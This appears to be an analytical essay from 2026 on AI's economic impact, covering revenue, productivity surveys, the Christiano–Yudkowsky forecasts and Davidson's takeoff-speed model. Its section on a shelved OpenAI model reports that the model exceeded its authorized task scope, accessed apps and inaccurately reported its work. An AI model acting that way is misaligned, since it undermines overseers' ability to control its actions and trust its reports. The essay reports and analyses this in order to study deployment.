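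Users can also choose which tasks to give AI, while a benchmark's designers choose its tasks in advance. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now use AI for some of this work. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, AI will keep failing all the tasks that remain, even though the company saves time on the ones it dropped.

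Price further narrows the choice of model. Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Sacra, and Sonnet 5.5 costs $10. An agent that writes two million tokens on a problem would therefore cost $100 with Fable and $20 with Sonnet, plus the charge for the tokens it reads. Either is cheap compared with a day of a lawyer's time. But if the agent replaced an hour of data entry by a person paid $25, only Sonnet would be worth using, and only if its work needed almost no checking.

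SemiAnalysis expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few industries in which a good answer is worth a great deal. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. If they are right, AI companies could earn enormous sums while most of the economy changes slowly. However, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that a given level of AI performance is getting cheaper faster than any earlier transformative technology did. A model as good as today's best may soon be cheap enough to use for those tasks.

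Falling prices also move some of the gain from sellers to users. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### The effect on GDP and productivity

AI has affected GDP in two ways, through the money companies spend on building it and through the extra work people do with it. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that investment in AI-related equipment, software, research and data centers accounted for about one percentage point of American growth in the first nine months of 2025. That estimate does not subtract imports. If a company spends $40 billion on a data center, including $25 billion on chips from Taiwan, American GDP rises by only $15 billion. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that after accounting for imports, AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025.

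Building data centers is a cost of AI, not a benefit. A country could raise its GDP for a few years by building data centers that nobody used. The benefit has to come from customers using them, and economists have mostly estimated it from surveys of how people spend their time.

In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that American workers used generative AI during 5.7 percent of their working hours in August 2025. They estimated from the workers' answers that it saved 1.6 percent of all working hours. From this they calculated that AI might have raised labor productivity by up to 1.3 percent since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, or slightly less than half a percentage point a year.

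These figures agree well with the experiments. If work that would have taken 7.3 hours took 5.7 hours with AI, people did 28 percent more per hour while using it, close to the 26 percent gain among the programmers at Microsoft and elsewhere. The total effect was small mainly because people used AI for so little of their work. But the survey figures rely on workers' own estimates, which were badly wrong in METR's first experiment, and on the assumption that workers did something equally useful with the time they saved.

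The current effect is probably larger. Stewart reports that the share of people who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled. If the hours people work with AI have also doubled since August 2025 and the saving per hour has stayed the same, the total gain would be about 2.6 percent. Better agents could also raise the saving per hour. Nobody has measured either change well enough to give a firm figure for late 2026.

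Company accounts do not show a gain of that size. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, looked at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms and found that neither their profit margins nor their inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had risen. The flat margins are weak evidence, because competition could have forced the companies to pass their savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence. Either the gains are too small to detect among the other things that affect a company's sales, or the saved time has not yet turned into more goods and services. This agrees with what most executives said in the surveys of firms.

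The American job market shows no sign of mass replacement either. Unemployment fell to 4.03 percent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026). Payrolls fell by 6,000 from the month before, which Berger considers normal variation. Low unemployment counts against AI having already replaced large numbers of workers, but productivity can rise without job losses.

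Anthropic and OpenAI's combined sales of $120 billion a year are about 0.1 percent of world output. If their customers gained $3 for every dollar they paid, the total benefit would be $360 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of world output, while Christiano's four-year test requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

### How the forecasts of 2021 turned out

When Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on in 2021, they discussed Codex, the OpenAI model that had just begun to power coding assistants. Christiano expected such tools to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then roughly double their revenue annually. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if their revenue stagnated or suddenly surged. OpenAI later withdrew the original model and reused its name for a coding agent, so the fairest test of these forecasts is the revenue of coding tools in general.

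The table starts Christiano's forecast at $10 million, the top of his range.

| Year | Revenue on Christiano's path | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10 million | GitHub, owned by Microsoft, tests Copilot, an assistant based on Codex |
| 2022 | $20 million | Copilot goes on sale to the public in June |
| 2024 | $80 million | Microsoft says Copilot is a bigger business than all of GitHub was in 2018 |
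| 2025 | $160 million | Claude Code passes $1 billion a year in November |
| 2026 | $320 million | Claude Code passes $2.5 billion a year in February |

The figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, come from InterCapital, an investment firm. PitchBook (2026), a private-company data provider, also puts Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year, and puts its share of the market for coding tools in large companies at 54 percent. GitHub reportedly had yearly revenue of at least $200 million when Microsoft bought it in 2018, so Copilot alone was probably well ahead of Christiano's path by 2024.

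Growth from $10 million in the summer of 2021 to $2.5 billion in February 2026 takes eight doublings in four and a half years, or one about every seven months. Claude Code alone was earning almost eight times what Christiano's path gives for all coding tools in 2026, so even a forecast four times higher would have been too low. On that path, coding tools would not have reached $1 billion a year until 2028.

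The growth of one product, Anthropic's Claude Code, looks like the leap in income that Yudkowsky had allowed for. It launched in February 2025, and nine months later customers were paying for it at a rate of $1 billion a year. Three months after that, the rate was $2.5 billion. Coding is also lightly regulated, and Yudkowsky had said he would look for a sudden jump in income in lightly regulated areas.

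The market as a whole grew more gradually. Programmers had been paying for Copilot since 2022, and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, was earning $100 million a year by the time Claude Code appeared. (Adding Cursor's later revenue to Anthropic's would count some money twice, because Cursor buys access to Claude.) Each generation of tools did more of the work than the one before and attracted more customers. Christiano correctly predicted that people would buy weak versions early and that the business would start small, but he was wrong enough about the pace that anyone who used his forecast to plan for 2026 would have been badly unprepared.

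His broader expectation that investment would grow with revenue has held up well. Anthropic alone spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, almost twice his 2021 estimate of annual worldwide spending on AI research and development. He also predicted that even a successful company's research would rarely be worth more than ten times what it cost. Sacra values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 12 times the $125 billion it had raised before its public offering. The comparison is rough because investors are valuing future profits and Anthropic had not spent all of the money, but it puts one of the most successful AI companies close to the tenfold return he thought would rarely be exceeded.

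The leap in coding revenue is clear evidence against Christiano's predicted growth rate but only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's general view, which allowed for almost any result and would have fit stagnation equally well. Neither man wrote down probabilities for each level of revenue, so we cannot calculate how much the result favors Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky was more definite about GDP. In his exchange with Christiano, he said that "world GDP is one of those things that wants to stay on a track" until AI ends the world abruptly. World growth is still about 3 percent, so GDP has stayed on track so far. But Christiano would also have expected ordinary growth in 2026. He had not predicted that output would take off by then, and companies do not yet spend the trillions on AI research that he expected to come first. Ordinary growth would start to favor Yudkowsky's view only if it continued while AI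 took over much more of people's work.

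## Would the period of partial automation last long enough to matter?

Claude Code was earning $1 billion a year within nine months of its launch, but a product can make money quickly and still be in use too briefly to change the economy. Suppose an AI system adds $2 trillion a year to world output until a much stronger one replaces it after nine months, for a total of $1.5 trillion. A system that adds $500 billion a year for ten years adds $5 trillion, and firms have time to reorganize their work around it. Christiano's prediction therefore depends on how long partial automation lasts before far more capable systems arrive.

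### Davidson's measure

Tom Davidson tried to estimate the length of this period in the model of takeoff speeds that he released in January 2023, when he worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2022. By "readily", he meant that automating the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganization. Since he measured what AI could do rather than how much it was used, takeoff in his sense could finish even if no firm adopted AI.

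His probabilities assume that human-level AI arrives by 2100, and he warned that new arguments could easily change them.

| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All cognitive tasks, if human-level AI is much easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The third column counts only tasks in AI research. Davidson expected AI to take over this work sooner than most other work, so takeoff measured this way starts earlier and lasts longer. The last column shows the results if training human-level AI takes 100,000 times less computing power than he thought most likely.

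### Distance and speed

Davidson divided the length of takeoff into a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective computing power developers need to train AI that could do every task than to train AI that could do a fifth of them. Effective computing power is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give both in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

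length of takeoff = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ orders of magnitude gained each year.

| Estimate | Distance | Gain each year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 6 months |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

Over the previous decade, the effective compute used in the largest training runs had grown by about one order of magnitude a year. Bigger budgets contributed 0.5 orders of magnitude, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computing 0.1. Davidson expected the contribution from budgets to fall to 0.3 during takeoff as companies ran short of money and chips. But he also expected AI to double the pace of progress in algorithms and hardware, which would raise total growth to 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about twentyfold, a year.

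He guessed that by the time AI could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it could do between 20 and 40 percent of those in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The effect would grow as AI took over more of the work, and in his simulations it shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. His model allowed for bottlenecks, and according to Astral Codex Ten, he set the parameter for them at a value that corresponds to a σ of about 0.67. Benjamin Jones's median estimate for research was 0.5, which would make the bottlenecks tighter and takeoff longer.

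The distance is harder to estimate. A human brain has about three times as many connections as a chimpanzee's. If a model three times as large also needs three times as much data, training it takes roughly ten times as much computing. The distance could be that short if chimpanzees fall below the 20 percent mark. It could be longer because AI is far better suited to some tasks than to others. Davidson pointed out that machines may have taken over more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, using methods that were far from able to do all of them.

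An outside reviewer preferred the second kind of evidence. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that comparisons of brains give only a minimum distance, and that Davidson should have used the largest of these minimums instead of averaging them. This would make takeoff longer. But the reviewer also thought a new technique had a good chance of producing human-level AI within the decade, much sooner than the model allowed. The criticism of brain comparisons is fair, since brains differ mainly in size while tasks differ in many ways, and AI's uneven record since then fits the reviewer's view better.

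Later in 2023, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson said that once AI could do all the cognitive work of AI researchers, software might improve ten times as fast, which would make training algorithms four orders of magnitude more efficient in a year. That exceeds his median estimate of the whole distance from 20 to 100 percent. If AI automates its own research well before it automates most other work, the rest of takeoff could therefore be very short. Davidson considered the need for slow, expensive experiments the strongest objection, though he thought millions of AI systems doing research might find ways to learn more from each experiment.

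Several forecasts from 2026 give dates for automating AI research, not new probabilities for Davidson's interval. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that AI never takes over the last fraction of the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his estimate for an earlier milestone, automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. If both of his central estimates are right, AI research will go from automated coding to full automation in about half a year.

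### From ability to use

Davidson's slides also show how fast world output grows in the median simulation as full automation approaches.

| Time until AI could do all cognitive tasks | Time for world output to double at that pace |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.7 years |

By interpolation between these figures, output would rise by roughly 85 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling began. Davidson's median case narrowly fails Christiano's four-year test, even though AI progress in the model is continuous. The margin is too small to mean much, but the model also assumes that people use AI as soon as it exists.

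A delay before use does not necessarily shorten the period in which weaker AI matters. Suppose that firms need three years to put the 20 percent system to work. If the system that can do everything also takes three years, both arrive late by the same amount, and the weaker one is in use for just as long as it would have been without any delay. It loses time only if the stronger system spreads faster:

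time weaker AI is in use = capability gap − lag for weaker AI + lag for stronger AI.

The table shows the result when the weaker system has a lag of three years.

| Capability gap | Stronger AI takes 3 years to deploy | Stronger AI takes 1 year | Stronger AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | never in use | never in use |
| 3 years | 3 years | 1 year | none |
| 10 years | 10 years | 8 years | 7 years |

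With a one-year gap and a one-year lag for the stronger system, firms would have the stronger system running after two years. They would still need another year to finish work on the weaker one, so they would presumably abandon it. With a ten-year gap, the weaker systems would have most of a decade to change how people work, whichever lag applies.

We can also estimate how long the period would need to last. Suppose that AI's share of all the work people now do climbs steadily from 20 to 100 percent, with σ at 0.3 and displaced workers quickly finding other jobs, as in the calculation used to check McCluskey's forecast. Output passes the four-year test if the climb takes at least a little over four years. In a faster climb, a one-year doubling begins before the first doubling is complete. By this standard, only the ten-year gap passes, and it does so in all three columns. Davidson gave even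 odds to a gap of less than three years, so the chance of passing would be somewhat below half.

Davidson expected stronger AI to spread more slowly. If AI remained under human control, he thought, the share of tasks it could do might rise from 20 to 100 percent in about three years, but the share it actually did would take about ten years to rise that much. Besides the usual delays, workers would resist being replaced, and people would hesitate to let AI make nearly all decisions. With AI use spreading this slowly, output could easily pass Christiano's test. But AI that could do everything would already exist for most of those ten years, and Christiano had predicted that weaker AI would transform the world before such AI arrived.

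### Could superintelligence come first?

People who expect superintelligence within a few years often conclude that the period of weaker AI will be too short to matter. A four-year doubling that started in December 2026 would end in December 2030, but Kokotajlo expects AI to have automated its own research by December 2028. METR's date of 2032 leaves enough time only if growth speeds up by 2028. The need for complementary investment leaves even less time, since many firms would first have to spend years reorganizing.

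Christiano answered in 2018 that deployment will speed up as AI improves, so between today's AI, which is slow to deploy, and very powerful AI, which will be fast, there will be AI that takes an intermediate time. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker, which needs little integration, is one example. The reply is plausible, but it does not by itself give the weaker systems more time in use. Suppose the first and last systems appear three years apart, and the deployment lag falls steadily from three years to zero over that period. The first system comes into use after three years. So does one that appears halfway through, with a lag of a year and a half, and so does the last. Firms would experience a single jump, even though systems with intermediate lags had existed. If the lag fell by the same amount over ten years instead, the three systems would come into use after three, six and a half, and ten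 years.

Christiano's reply therefore works only if lags shrink more slowly than AI improves. Davidson's reviewer raised a related difficulty for Christiano's opponents. Growth can become explosive only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero, because each improvement has to be in use before it can speed up the next. A delay that short is easier to imagine inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research at once, than in hospitals or on building sites. That makes it more likely that AI will improve rapidly while economic output lags behind.

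Davidson estimated a chance of about 15 percent that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when AI capable of disempowering humanity first appeared. He thought this unlikely because $3 trillion corresponds to only about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60 percent of them by then.

His 15 percent now looks low if Christiano is right that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance that such AI could exist within a year. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are worth about $360 billion a year, an eighth of Davidson's threshold, their annual value would have to double three times in twelve months to reach the threshold.

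### Selling a model or keeping it

Weaker systems are also used for less time if their developers do not sell them. As AI becomes better at research, a company has more reason to keep its best model for itself. Suppose a company can spend a year renting out the model and the chips it runs on for $10 billion, or use them in its own research and finish the next model three months sooner. If the next model will earn an extra $20 billion a year, those three months are worth $5 billion, so the company should sell access. If a better AI researcher could save nine months, the time saved would be worth $15 billion, and the company should keep the model.

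Davidson saw this as a reason why AI might have little economic effect before superintelligence. But he also expected companies to make the easiest sales, because revenue attracts investment. If the leaders didn't serve customers, he expected rivals to specialize in doing so. Anthropic's accounts support his expectation about sales so far, since revenue from customers covered nearly all of its operating costs in the first nine months of 2026. If a company in its position stopped selling, it would have to raise that money from investors.

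OpenAI has been releasing models quickly too. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A firm could hardly have reorganized around one model before the next appeared. Frequent releases support Christiano's claim that weaker versions reach the market first, but they also give firms less time to benefit from each version, unless the work of adopting it carries over to the next.

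In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of the more advanced Claude Mythos 5, to which it tightly restricted access, according to Newsday (2026). Customers could buy the weaker system while only selected users had the stronger one, much as Christiano would expect. However, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of fears about cybersecurity, and restrictions to prevent harm may become more common as models grow more capable. Revenue from public models would then be an increasingly poor measure of what AI can do.

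### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standards (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Gangwar reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one on two tests, which covered staying within the authorized scope of a task and reporting what it had done.

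Both failures make a model less valuable as well as more dangerous. An employer can let an agent work unsupervised only if it keeps to its task and reports its work accurately. If it hides its mistakes, someone has to check everything it did, which removes much of the saving from a longer time horizon. A more capable model can therefore be harder to deploy than the one before it.

The decision also kept a weaker system, GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI's top model for longer. OpenAI had launched it only weeks earlier and would no longer replace it in October. If companies regularly hold back stronger models while selling weaker ones, partial AI systems will have more time to spread. But that depends on the companies' choices. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision but objected to leaving it to a private company. A developer with less money or facing a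 stronger rival might have released the same model.

### The June export order

The American government interrupted the use of models already on sale. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model or giving any foreign national access. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

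Although the order did not forbid Americans to use the models, Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organizations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes the episode as part of closer American oversight of new models, prompted by fears that foreign military intelligence could misuse them.

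A 19-day gap is too short to affect the four-year test, and Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter. The order covered only its two newest models, which had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on them.

An interruption would cost a firm far more if it had already replaced its staff. Suppose an AI system saves $1 million a year and becomes unavailable for 19 days. If workers use it only as an assistant, they can go back to their old methods, and the firm loses about $52,000 in savings. If the firm has dismissed those workers and loses $100,000 each day the work stops, it loses $1.9 million, almost twice the system's annual savings. A firm that fears another government order has good reason to keep some of its staff or arrange for another company's model to take over. Either precaution makes automation less profitable and slows its spread,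 even if the order never comes.
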